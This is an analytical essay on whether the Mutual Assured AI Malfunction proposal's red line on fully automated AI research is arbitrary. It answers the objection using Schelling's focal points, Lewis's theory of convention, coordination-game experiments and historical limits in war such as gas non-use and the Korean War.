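# Focal points and conventional red lines as an answer to the charge that an AI automation threshold is arbitrary

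## The proposed red line on automated AI research and the charge that it is arbitrary

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a 2025 proposal to prevent any one state from using artificial intelligence to dominate the others. States would threaten to disable a rival's AI project if it came close to giving that rival overwhelming power, and the expectation of this would lead each state to hold back. The main target is AI research that AI systems carry out without human researchers. Critics answer that AI takes over research gradually, so any limit is arbitrary, and that nobody will believe a threat based on an arbitrary limit. A possible reply draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who held that limits between rivals work largely because each side expects the other to observe them.

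### Deterrence, red lines and bright lines

Deterrence means dissuading another party from an action by threatening harmful consequences or by making the action likely to fail. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, illustrates this with Taiwan. The United States tries to dissuade China from invading the island by holding out the prospect of military intervention and severe economic consequences. This works only if the threat is credible, meaning that Chinese leaders believe the United States is able to respond and would choose to do so despite the harm to itself.

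A red line is an act that a state says or implies will bring a forceful response. In the Taiwan case, it is the start of a large-scale attack, although Washington deliberately leaves its response vague. A state could usually draw such a line in several places. *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation* (Altman and Miller, 2017) mentions three for a country that seems to be working towards a bomb: enriching uranium, building a weapon, and testing one.

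A bright line is a rule whose breach is obvious and doesn't require a judgement of degree. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a bright line, unlike a duty to drive with reasonable care. Not all red lines are bright, and rivals look for the parts that are unclear. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) examined every land grab since 1918 and found that two-thirds of them targeted a geographical grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island lying awkwardly between two countries.

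### The proposal and its trigger

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, introduced MAIM in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Some months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the case in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a response to critics. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undo nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on assurances of peaceful intent, but they can disrupt large AI projects, which currently depend on enormous and conspicuous datacentres. They would therefore threaten to do so, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that open communication and mutual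 inspection can turn these threats into a stable arrangement.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still devastate the other after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of action before a project succeeds. The choice of red line therefore matters a good deal, because a state that pre-empts has no attack to respond to and must choose when to act in the middle of someone else's research programme.

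*Superintelligence Strategy* does not define the red line precisely, but Hendrycks later gave an example, which Abecassis quotes, of a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The paper's term for this is an intelligence recursion, "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". The example concerns how AI is used, so a laboratory could own a model capable of doing research unaided without crossing the line, provided it did not set thousands of copies to work on the model's successor.

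The main reason for singling out automated AI research is that it could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that either leading power would pull decisively ahead, since China trails the United States by only about six months. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the gap is small but argue that a few months' head start may become insurmountable in a recursion, where AI systems do the research at machine speed and their number can grow with the supply of computers. To show that the industry is thinking along these lines, they cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has discussed fitting a decade's research into a year or a month.

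A recursion would also be a safety risk. AI systems would have broad freedom to design their successors with only distant human oversight, so the state running the project might lose control of the result, and even its allies would have reason to be alarmed. A red line on recursion also has a practical advantage, because Hendrycks expects a recursion to last months and be visible from outside, which would give rivals time to react.

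These are reasons to fear the results of a recursion, but they do not show where it begins between today's research assistants and a laboratory without people.

### The complaint about smooth progress

Abecassis's essay for MIRI contains a checklist of seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them concern the red line:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
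2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. The deterring state can communicate the line clearly.

The first condition excludes lines that a state could get around. If a state could reach superintelligence while a handful of human researchers stayed nominally in charge, a line at "no humans" would fail even if everyone respected it. The third excludes thresholds so vague that the two sides would interpret them differently. The defenders agree on this point. Hendrycks and Khoja call "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) a vacuous threshold, and accept that a threat tied to it would not shape a rival's expectations.

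Abecassis thinks the recursion line does badly on all three and also comes very late. Part of the problem is that progress towards it is gradual. Each new model speeds up human researchers somewhat more than the last, and Abecassis expects the speed-up to keep rising smoothly, which would let a rival advance in increments too small to fight over. A state can also approach the line without aiming at automated research, because a model that is better at programming in general is also better at the programming that AI research requires, and developers can keep extending a model's abilities after training it.

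AI researchers mostly describe the automation of their field as gradual. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described AI systems that first help with code, then work with increasing independence, and eventually make discoveries. The paper divides this path into three stages: a speed-up of human work, collaboration in which AI handles sub-tasks under human direction, and full automation of the research cycle. The first two are hard to tell apart even in the quotations used to illustrate them. Both quotations come from the same participant, who imagines a fivefold gain in coding speed in one and a gain of three to five times in the other.

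These are opinions about the future from a small, self-selected group (the team had invited 182 people), who did not all agree. Several participants, academics more often than company researchers, saw major obstacles, and one said a "quantum leap" was needed. If they are right, automation may arrive with a jump after all.

Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI development with mutual assured destruction, under which a state tolerates its enemy's missiles and responds when the enemy launches them. A launch is unmistakable, but they argue that AI development contains no such event. They ask at what point in a gradual American advance China is supposed to draw its line.

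The contrast is fair for nuclear attack but weaker for the spread of nuclear weapons, which is arguably the closer parallel because there too one state tries to stop another from acquiring something. Wildeford and Delaney say in a footnote that the red line for the spread of weapons is also quite clear: a state without recognised nuclear status builds them. But Altman and Miller mention a range of possible red lines, which suggests that governments have had to choose among several stages of a long process, and uranium enrichment is itself a matter of degree.

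### The objection as a chain of premises

None of these critics sets the objection out formally. Stated as premises, it would go something like this:

1. The automation of AI research is continuous.
2. No point on the continuum differs in kind from the points next to it.
3. A line that marks no difference in kind commands no belief. Rivals will not expect anyone to use force over it.
4. A threat without belief behind it does not deter.

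If all four hold, no automation threshold can deter anybody.

Suppose two rival states adopt a threshold at the point where AI systems do 80 per cent of the work in a leading laboratory. If one state's laboratory reaches 79 per cent, the other does nothing, but at 81 it is supposed to carry out its threat. Those two percentage points add almost nothing to the danger, while carrying out the threat might start a war, so the threatening state has strong reason not to act. Its rival can foresee this and keeps automating. The same reasoning applies to a threshold of 70 or 90 per cent.

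The second premise does not follow from the first and needs its own defence. Water warms continuously and still boils at a definite temperature. Automation might likewise have a natural boundary, where it changes sharply regardless of what anyone expects. One researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that models reach a "bootstrapping level" when they can evaluate their own answers, and that beyond it human time no longer limits progress. If so, the objection fails before its claims about threats matter. But this is one person's conjecture, and it would be unwise to base a deterrence policy on it.

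The fourth premise is nearly true by definition, given what credibility means (a threat can be vague about its trigger and still be believed). The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which is a general claim about what makes threats believable. Because that claim is not specific to AI, the history of other limits between rivals can provide evidence for or against it.

Schelling's work gives a reason to reject the charge of arbitrariness. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), Schelling asked why states had gone six decades without using nuclear weapons in war. Destructive power could not be the whole explanation, because by 1961 engineers could make nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional explosives, and even these small weapons stayed off limits. "It is simply an established convention that nuclear weapons are different,"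 he said, and by convention he meant something that arises as if by agreement.

A defender of the third premise could reply that perhaps people respect a real difference in kind, since nuclear weapons release energy by a different physical process from chemical explosives. Schelling did not deny this difference, but he claimed that "a large part" of the weapons' uniqueness comes from people perceiving them as unique, which leaves some part for other causes. The nuclear case therefore weakens the third premise but does not quite refute it. It does show that states can respect a line even when there is no gap in the amount of harm between one side and the other.

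Applied to AI, the reply can grant the first two premises. Automating 81 per cent of AI research need not differ in kind from automating 79 per cent. But if both governments have come to treat 80 per cent as the limit, and each knows that the other does, exceeding it breaks an understanding between them. A government might well respond to that breach even if it would not respond to a rise of two percentage points in itself.

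### What "arbitrary" can mean

How far this gets depends on what the critic means by "arbitrary", a word that can cover four separate complaints.

Calling the line arbitrary can mean that it has no natural boundary beneath it, which is the second premise, or that it could equally have been drawn elsewhere. A line can be arbitrary in one of these senses without being arbitrary in the other. Cars keep left in Britain and right in France, and although left and right are distinct, either would have served. A voting age of 18 is the reverse case. Nothing changes sharply in a person on that birthday, but setting the age at 3 or 60 would not have had the same result.

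Schelling's reply applies to both complaints. If a line gets its authority from mutual expectation, it doesn't have to mark a sharp change in the underlying thing. Alternatives are also part of what makes something a convention, since a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to, even though another regularity could have served instead. But two states facing dozens of equally good thresholds still have the practical difficulty of choosing the same one.

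"Arbitrary" may instead mean that the line does not match the harm. A 2013 Carnegie Endowment commentary criticized red lines over chemical weapons in the Syrian civil war for this reason. Its author had no doubt that such weapons warranted a strong response, but found the distinction arbitrary when, by the United Nations' count, conventional means had already killed more than 70,000 people in two years. Automation thresholds have a similar problem. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concretely one defines a red line, the less closely it tracks the danger that prompted it. A score on a coding benchmark is easy to state but may be poor evidence of whether a recursion is near. Shared expectation does not solve this problem, because two states could observe a threshold faithfully for years while the dangerous work went on beneath it.

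The remaining objection is that nobody can detect when the line is crossed, so in practice it falls wherever a state's intelligence service guesses. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that the things outsiders can count, such as chips and datacentres, are poor guides to progress when a better algorithm may matter as much. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which surprised senior American policymakers. A state that misreads the signs may sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja look to inspection and verification for a remedy. Abecassis argues that the original proposal is circular, because it would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but the threat needs a line that states can monitor, and they cannot monitor it without inspections. Schelling's reply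 does not address this dispute, because a government can hardly expect restraint from a rival if it cannot tell restraint from concealment.

An appeal to convention could help meet the third condition on Abecassis's checklist, communicating the line, and could help make a threat believable. The other two conditions depend on what AI systems can do just short of the threshold and on what rivals can see.

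## What a focal point is and how well it works

Two states that would both accept some limit on automated research still have to agree on which limit. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, models this problem as a coordination game, in which the players do well only if their choices fit together. In the simplest version, two people, A and B, who cannot communicate, each say heads or tails, and each wins $10 if they say the same thing. In the table, A's prize comes first and B's second.

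| | B says heads | B says tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A says heads** | $10, $10 | $0, $0 |
| **A says tails** | $0, $0 | $10, $10 |

Both matching pairs are equilibria, which means that neither player could gain by changing only their own choice. (In a third equilibrium, both players toss a coin and match half the time.) The prizes give no reason to prefer one matching pair to the other, because swapping the words "heads" and "tails" throughout the table leaves the game unchanged. Thinking about the other player doesn't help either. A should say heads if B is going to, but B will say heads only if B expects A to, and so on without end.

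### Schelling's questionnaire

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives the example of a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Each looks for a place so obvious that the other will be sure it is obvious to both of them, and they will probably find each other. Such a place is a focal point, an option that people converge on because each expects the others to pick it. A focal point usually has salience, meaning that it stands out from the alternatives to everyone involved.

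Schelling tried a series of puzzles on what he called an unscientific sample. When people had to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 said heads and 6 said tails, so two random members of the group would have matched about three times in four. In another puzzle, people had to divide $100 into two piles the same way as their partner to win, and 36 of 41 split it evenly. Asked to tick the same square as a partner in a grid of sixteen, 24 of 41 chose the upper left corner. Two of these respondents would both have ticked that corner about a third of the time, while random ticking would produce a match one time in sixteen. Schelling also asked where and when people would go to meet somebody in New York City if neither had any instructions. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

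Most of these solutions are prominent in some way, but prominence depends on who is choosing. Schelling thought his respondents might have chosen Grand Central because they were in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive there. People lost on a circular plain might all walk to its centre, but on an irregular plain only mathematicians would expect to meet at the centre of gravity.

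A focal point also has to be unique, or close to it. In another puzzle, two parachutists land in different places, each with a copy of the same map, and must find each other without communicating. On a map with one house and many crossroads, 11 people chose the house, so they all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. With many houses and one crossroads, people went to the crossroads. If there are three similar houses, two people who both head for a house have only a one in three chance of meeting, even though a house may be more noticeable in itself than a crossroads.

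The feature that makes an option unique can be trivial. Schelling asked people to vote in the second round of an election where their only aim was to vote for the winner. When one candidate had led the first round, 20 of 22 voted for the leader. He then tied two candidates for first place, intending to show how hard it is to coordinate without a leader, but 16 of 18 chose the one listed earlier. Schelling concluded that people will use whatever clue they can find, and that "any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key".

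### When the players want different things

None of these players cared which option they matched on, but rivals usually do, so Schelling changed the prizes. If both players say heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2. If both say tails, the prizes are reversed. If their answers differ, neither gets anything. Economists call this kind of game a battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments.

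If both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, they match half the time and receive $2.50 on average when they do, so each can expect $1.25. The game also has an equilibrium in which the players mix their choices, which pays slightly less. Let *p* be the probability that A says heads. B is willing to mix only if heads and tails pay B the same on average, which requires 2*p* = 3(1 − *p*), so *p* is 3/5. By the same reasoning, B says tails with probability 3/5. They then match with probability (3/5 × 2/5) + (2/5 × 3/5), or 48 per cent, and each can expect $1.20.

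If both regard heads as the obvious choice, A gets $3 and B gets $2. B would prefer to match on tails but cannot arrange that without a way to tell A, and $2 is well above $1.20 or $1.25. B therefore has good reason to accept the focal point even though it favors A.

Sixteen of the 22 people in A's position said heads, and so did 15 of the 22 in B's. Schelling points out that together they did substantially better than if they had chosen at random. However, only the A's gained. If every A is paired with every B, they match 58 per cent of the time. The A's win $1.66 on average and the B's win $1.25, which is what the B's would have won if both sides had tossed coins.

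Stronger cues produced more agreement. Three players holding the letters A, B and C had to write the letters in the same order. The player whose letter came first would get $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Thirty-three of 40 people wrote ABC, including 14 of the 16 who held C. In a military version of the map puzzle, two opposing commanders each had to draw the line their troops would occupy, and they would fight if the lines overlapped or left a gap. Twenty-eight people drew the line along the river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 ways of pairing them as opponents would have avoided a battle.

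Extra information can destroy a focal point. Schelling told two players that they had incomes of $100 and $150 and had to cover a tax of $25 between them. Each had to write down a share without consulting the other. Most people chose shares in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added facts about family size and spending habits, most people on both incomes split the tax equally. Each new fact was a possible reason for a different division, so income no longer stood out.

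### Convention and common knowledge

These puzzles are single encounters, but a limit between states has to last. The philosopher David Lewis used Schelling's coordination games to explain lasting patterns of behaviour in *Convention* (1969). Some of the ideas are much older, and Sugden, in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, traces many of them to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. On Lewis's definition, a regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if the following things are true in almost every instance, and are common knowledge in the group:

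1. Almost everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform.
3. Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Almost everyone prefers that one more person conform, provided that almost everyone else does.
5. There is an incompatible regularity that almost everyone would prefer one more person to follow, if almost everyone else were following that one.

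Driving on the left is a clear example of a convention. A British driver wants any other driver to keep left, but would want them to keep right if the rest of the country did. Lewis thought that precedent often keeps a convention going, because the solution that worked last time stands out the next time.

Common knowledge is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. In Schelling's parachutist example, each parachutist has a map and knows that the other has one. If each had a map but thought the other had none, the single house would be equally prominent to both, but neither would have any reason to go there, since neither would expect the other to know about it. Similarly, two governments could each decide in private that 80 per cent automation is the natural limit, but the figure cannot guide what they expect of each other until each knows that the other thinks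 so and knows that this knowledge is mutual.

Rivals have the most trouble meeting the third condition. In the $3/$2 game, the players agree that any match is better than none, but each prefers a different match. Experiments can test how strongly players can disagree in this way before a focal point stops working.

### Label salience in the laboratory

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared people who simply answered a question with people who tried to give the same answer as a partner. Lecture slides by Geurts (2015) reproduce some of the results. When asked to name any year, 8 per cent of those who simply answered chose 1971, their most common answer. Among those trying to match, 61 per cent chose 1990, presumably because it was the current year. The most common colour was blue for those who simply answered and red for those trying to match. People trying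 to coordinate therefore look for an answer that a partner would also find, rather than just stating a preference and hoping that others share it.

Here, too, the players had no reason to care which answer they matched on. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested what happens when they do. In an unpaid pilot in Chicago, players could meet at the Sears Tower, then world-famous, or the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When each player would get $100 at either place, 90 per cent chose the Sears Tower. The researchers then raised one player's prize to $101 at the Sears Tower and the other's to $101 at the AT&T Building. The share choosing the Sears Tower fell to 58 per cent among players who would get $101 there and 61 per cent among those who would get $100. At those rates, the chance of meeting falls from 82 per cent to 52.

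They repeated the test for real money with the labels X and Y, where X is the more salient. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey Crawford co-wrote, reports the choices in each role, and the last column is calculated from those choices.

| Prizes for a match | Chose X when it favoured the partner | Chose X when it favoured themselves | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
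| $5 and $5 | 76% (no favourite) | 76% (no favourite) | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, conclude that labels lose much of their effectiveness once payoffs are even slightly unequal. A difference of ten cents brought coordination well below what tossing coins would achieve.

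How the players failed also depended on the size of the difference. Most people in both roles chose the option that favoured their partner when the difference was ten cents, and the option that favoured themselves when it was a dollar or more.

*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* explains this by proposing that people reason only a few steps ahead and start by assuming that a naive partner leans towards the larger prize. Suppose, for illustration, that a player gives the partner a 54 per cent chance of choosing the partner's own favourite. Giving way is then worth 0.54 × $5, or $2.70. Insisting is worth 0.46 × $5.10, or about $2.35, in the ten-cent game, and 0.46 × $6, or $2.76, in the one-dollar game. The player therefore gives way in the first game and insists in the second. If the partner reasons the same way, they fail to coordinate in both games.

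Schelling's players were instead using what economists call team reasoning. A team reasoner asks which rule would be best for both players if both followed it, which here is to go by the label and ignore the ten cents. Laboratory subjects seem to use both kinds of reasoning, and researchers haven't settled when they use each.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran similar games with larger and smaller prizes. Larger prizes led more people to choose the salient label when payoffs were equal, but made no difference to coordination when payoffs were unequal.

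### Tests that look more like bargaining

Choosing between X and Y is a rather bare model of a negotiation. *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) uses a game closer to a dispute over territory. Two players see a grid with a home base for each of them and some discs worth money. Without communicating, each claims one or more discs. If they claim any of the same discs, both get nothing. Otherwise, each keeps what they claimed. In some games each disc is nearer to one base, which suggests an obvious division, and in others the layout suggests none. The table covers the games with two discs and uses figures from *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020). The percentages are the share of the available money that the players could expect to win.

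| Values of the two discs | No spatial cue | One disc nearer each base |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| 6 and 5 | 48.6% | 64.8% |
| 8 and 3 | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| 10 and 1 | 35.0% | 36.9% |

The cue still helped when one player would get 20 per cent more than the other, a gap that had ruined coordination in the X and Y games. It helped only a little when the shares were 8 to 3, and made no significant difference when they were 10 to 1. Isoni and colleagues read these results as support for Schelling, and Crawford's group read theirs as showing a limit to his idea, but the two sets of data are compatible. Conflict of interest weakens a focal point, and how quickly depends on how naturally the cue connects each player with a share.

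Making the cue more obvious also helps. In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) asked players to choose the same slice of a pie as their partner. The pie had two, three, seven or eleven slices, one red and the rest white, so the red slice stood out more as the number grew. In four games where the players preferred different slices, 53 to 55 per cent chose red from the two-slice pie and 72 to 77 per cent from the eleven-slice pie. The chance of a match rose from about 50 per cent to around 60, compared with 85 per cent when the players' preferences did not conflict.

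In a second experiment by Rojo Arjona and colleagues, each person saw all four kinds of pie. Between 66 and 85 per cent now chose red from the two-slice pie in the same four games, even though nobody learned how they had done until the end. The researchers favour the explanation that people who notice the odd slice in a large pie then apply the same rule to a small one. If so, practice with a focal point in easy cases can make it work in harder ones.

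A conspicuous option that is worse for everyone can draw people away from a better one. In another of the pie games, one white slice paid both players 11 and every other slice, including the red one, paid 10. Only 4 per cent chose red when the pie had two slices, but 27 per cent did when it had eleven, and the chance of a match fell from 93 per cent to 59.

Cues about the players seem to lose less of their effect than cues about the options when the players prefer different outcomes. A review by Isoni and colleagues describes a 1993 experiment by Cooper and others in which, if two players matched on an option, one got 600 points and the other 200, and the option determined who got more. Pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome 19 per cent of the time, and 62 per cent of the time when the first player moved earlier but the second could not see the move. Moving first did not change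 the payoffs or reveal the first player's choice, but it gave both players a reason to think of one of them as the leader.

### What the experiments imply for rivals

States choosing an automation threshold would have conflicting interests. The leading state would want a high limit, which leaves it more room to automate, and the state behind would want a low one. Judging by the experiments, a figure being round or familiar would not be enough to make them settle on it. A chance of about 50% that both states will choose the same figure is too low for either to base a threat on it.

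How the states fail to coordinate also matters. Suppose the candidate thresholds are 70 and 90 per cent, and the leader prefers 90 while its rival prefers 70. If each defers to the other, the leader stops at 70 and the rival would have acted only at 90, so the mismatch is harmless. If each insists on its own preference, the leader goes to 85, believing this is allowed, and the rival attacks its datacentres. In the laboratory, players insisted on their own preference whenever the prizes differed by more than a slight amount.

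States have advantages over laboratory subjects, who mostly meet once, as strangers, and cannot talk. But talking changes what counts as a focal point. Isoni and colleagues report a version of the disc game in which players had 90 seconds to make and revise visible claims. The players mainly tried to leave no money unclaimed and then to keep the shares as equal as possible. Schelling had expected cues such as the position of the discs to work in open negotiation too, and they did, but they affected only who got the larger share when an equal division was impossible.

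This suggests that a salient threshold would have a better chance if it also imposed similar burdens on both sides. Perfect equality may not be necessary. The same review describes a game in which the same player gets more wherever the two match, so they have nothing to argue about. Players coordinated better in that game than when they preferred different outcomes, even with prizes of 17 and 4. A trailing state might therefore accept a limit that leaves its rival ahead, if every other feasible limit would do the same. Some players may even turn down an advantage. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025) found this among people favoured by the position of the discs.

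What stands out may also differ between countries. In an experiment by Jackson and Xing that the review covers, Indian and American participants chose among three options, one of which paid both players equally. Indians were more likely than Americans to choose an unequal option when the experimenters drew attention to it, while Americans responded more strongly when the experimenters drew attention to the equal option. Each government would therefore need to know what stands out to the other.

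All these games also leave out the temptation to cheat. A player who expects the partner to say heads wants to say heads too, but a state that expects its rival to stop at 80 per cent may prefer to go on to 95 in secret. If so, mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, and salience cannot make it one, because a focal point only helps people choose among arrangements that each would keep to if the others did. For a threshold to hold, the states would have to expect both restraint and a response to a breach, and that response would have to outweigh the gain from the breach.

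## Schelling's argument that limits in war are conventions

Schelling developed his ideas about focal points partly to explain limited wars, in which enemies fight without using all the weapons and troops, or attacking all the targets, available to them. Such enemies want different things, can barely communicate and often have good reason to cheat, so they resemble two states watching each other's AI laboratories more closely than the people in the experiments did. They still have to find a limit that both will observe. Schelling thought they could do this by tacit bargaining, which means reaching an understanding through actions and guesses rather than through open negotiation (explicit bargaining).

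### The claim that a small nuclear weapon is just another weapon

In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling answers what he calls the "just-another-weapon" argument. By the late 1950s, engineers had made nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use with modest equipment, as well as nuclear depth charges and rockets for air combat. An accurate, low-yield nuclear weapon has much the same effect as heavy artillery. Supporters of the argument concluded that nobody had reason to treat such a weapon as special, and that an army could use it in a limited war without endangering the war's other limits.

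The objection that automation thresholds are arbitrary also infers that no limit can hold on a scale without breaks. Schelling largely accepts the premise for nuclear weapons, saying that their technical characteristics no longer gave much reason, if any, to treat them differently in a limited war. But he rejects the conclusion, because the argument considers only what weapons do and not how enemies come to recognise limits.

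Several familiar limits in war do not rest on a physical difference. The land a hundred miles north of the Soviet–Iranian border is much like the land a hundred miles south of it, but a Western army that crossed the border would have changed the war it was fighting. A war also changes when soldiers of a new nationality join it, even if they fight the same way as those already there.

Schelling argues that no law obliged the Soviet Union to treat a small incursion as a new kind of war, or obliged China to retaliate, rather than simply resist, if American troops crossed the Yalu River from North Korea. This is his answer to the objection that borders and nationalities are legal facts, while the line between nuclear and other weapons is a fiction. He calls such distinctions "legalistic", meaning that people argue from them as they would from a law although no authority enforces them.

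Other distinctions have even less to do with law. The United States gave the French equipment for their war in Indochina but sent no troops. In the Greek civil war it provided equipment, leadership and advice, but again no combat troops. Governments regarded sending troops as a different act from sending guns, although an economist could object that equipment and manpower are interchangeable.

### Where a limit gets its authority

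Schelling's own account of limits has roughly five steps:

1. Each side would rather fight within some limit than without any, even if they disagree about which limit.
2. They cannot negotiate freely, so each has to guess what the other will observe.
3. Their guesses will meet only at a limit that stands out to both of them.
4. Once each expects the other to observe that limit, and to react if it is breached, each has a reason to observe it.
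5. A side that breaks the limit cannot count on finding another in time, so even a limit it dislikes may be worth keeping.

Physical differences matter only at the third step, as one of several things that can make a limit stand out. Schelling writes that "the authority is in the expectations themselves", and not in whatever they have attached to. People who thought it irrational to treat nuclear weapons differently often asked why nobody proposed to ban bows and arrows, which also kill and maim. Schelling answers that there is a tradition of using bows and arrows when they are useful, and a tradition of not using nuclear weapons.

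The Soviet border shows how the last two steps work. If Western troops crossed it, they would have no obvious place to stop, and the Soviet government would know this. If it let a small crossing pass, it would concede that its territory was open to a gradually expanding war. It would therefore have reason to react strongly to an advance of one mile, even if the mile itself is worthless. A line can thus protect against salami tactics, in which each step is too small to be worth a forceful response, because one of those steps also breaks a rule.

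Schelling points out that a state may not want limits to look possible. He imagines two people in a plane, one of whom will fly carelessly if he is sure they could find each other after bailing out. The other might refuse to discuss a meeting place to keep him careful. Soviet leaders could likewise refuse to discuss limits on nuclear war, because Americans would be slower to start one if they doubted it would stay limited. A state that wanted to keep its rival well away from automated AI research might refuse to specify a threshold for the same reason.

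But this vagueness weakens deterrence. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* (1966), argues that a threat can change someone's behaviour only if they know which behaviour will bring the harm and can avoid it by complying. A rival that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to slow down.

Limits in war also fit Lewis's definition of a convention only loosely. His last condition requires that if almost everyone followed an alternative, they would want any one more party to follow it too. Free use of small nuclear weapons is a possible alternative to non-use, but a state whose enemies used them freely would hardly want one more enemy to join in. The choice of which limit to observe is conventional in Lewis's sense, but states keep to the limit more out of fear of what the other side will do if they don't.

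### Gas and Korea

Schelling's main examples are the non-use of gas in the Second World War and the restraint on both sides in Korea. He treats the understanding about gas as largely tacit. (Japan did use gas against China.) The European powers that fought the war had all signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, but he does not think their signatures explain their restraint. The protocol gave them a rule they could keep if they chose, and the threat of retaliation with gas enforced it.

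He then asks what other rule they could have reached without talking. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for the defending side, only from shells and vehicles, or only after a warning. Some would have made sense, and several might have been fairer in their effect on the war. But "no gas" left no details to guess, while with these other rules each side would have had to guess which one the other had in mind, and a wrong guess might have ended the chance of any limit.

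In Korea, the United States did not bomb targets across the Yalu or use nuclear weapons. The communist side did not bomb South Korea, including the vital port area of Pusan, or attack American bases in Japan, and it fired on American ships at sea only from shore batteries. Within these limits, both sides fought as hard as they could. The limits followed conspicuous features. Water surrounded most of the battlefield, a river marked the main northern border, and the 38th parallel, which had divided North from South before the war, became a strong focal point for a stalemate. The main alternative was the narrow "waist" of the peninsula, where either army could have stopped without seeming to intend a further advance or retreat.

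These cases show that enemies can keep to limits without negotiating them. They are weaker evidence that salience was the reason. Both sides in Korea feared a larger war, and governments that feared it enough might have stayed south of the Yalu even if no river had marked the border. The countries that refrained from using gas also feared retaliation. The two explanations are compatible, because fear gives enemies a motive to have some limit, and Schelling's theory is about which limit they will find. He says his analysis gives no strong new sense of how probable a tacit agreement is, only a better idea of where to look for its terms.

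### What a first breach does

If a limit exists because people expect others to observe it, breaking it once could destroy it. Schelling draws this conclusion about nuclear weapons. He finds it hard to imagine that, if somebody had already used them in one limited war, people would feel as strongly in the next that they were different from other weapons. The United States could not use them where convenient and then rely on the distinction to restrain its enemies.

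Schelling illustrates the point with Quemoy, a small island close to the Chinese mainland that the Nationalist government on Taiwan held and the communists shelled in 1958. If the United States used nuclear weapons to defend it, he argues, American leaders should care much less about the island's fate than about the precedents the exchange would set. Chinese or Soviet leaders, in responding, would likewise care less about whether nuclear weapons helped an invasion than about not accepting a submissive role in the new kind of war. He compares this to a boy threatening a teacher with a switchblade, after which the teacher will probably feel that the original quarrel is no longer the main issue.

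Schelling developed this argument in *Arms and Influence*, long passages of which appear in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). When one side crosses a threshold, the other may respond because its military position has worsened, or because it wants to punish the breach and restore the rule. Schelling attributes China's entry into the Korean War to the military motive, since American forces were about to conquer all of Korea and he could find no obvious incident that released China from an obligation to stay out. He contrasts this with an episode in late 1964, when Syrian artillery, which had often fired on Israeli military outposts, fired on civilians. Israel had previously replied from the ground, but this time it used aircraft. Schelling had heard that this was partly because a serious departure from routine deserved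 one in return.

For an automation threshold, the important motive is punishing a breach, since a rise of a point or two hardly changes the military position.

The claim that a first breach destroys a limit is nevertheless too strong as a general rule, as Korea itself shows. North Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel in June 1950, South Korean and American-led forces crossed it in the other direction that autumn, and Chinese and North Korean forces came back over it in the winter. The front still settled near the parallel in 1951, so a line that fails to stop an army can evidently still become a place to stop the war. In the Second World War, too, breaking some rules did not lead countries to abandon the rest. In Isegoria's extracts, Schelling remarks that countries kept to the Geneva rules on prisoners and hospitals to a remarkable extent, even while they carried out reprisals against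 civilians.

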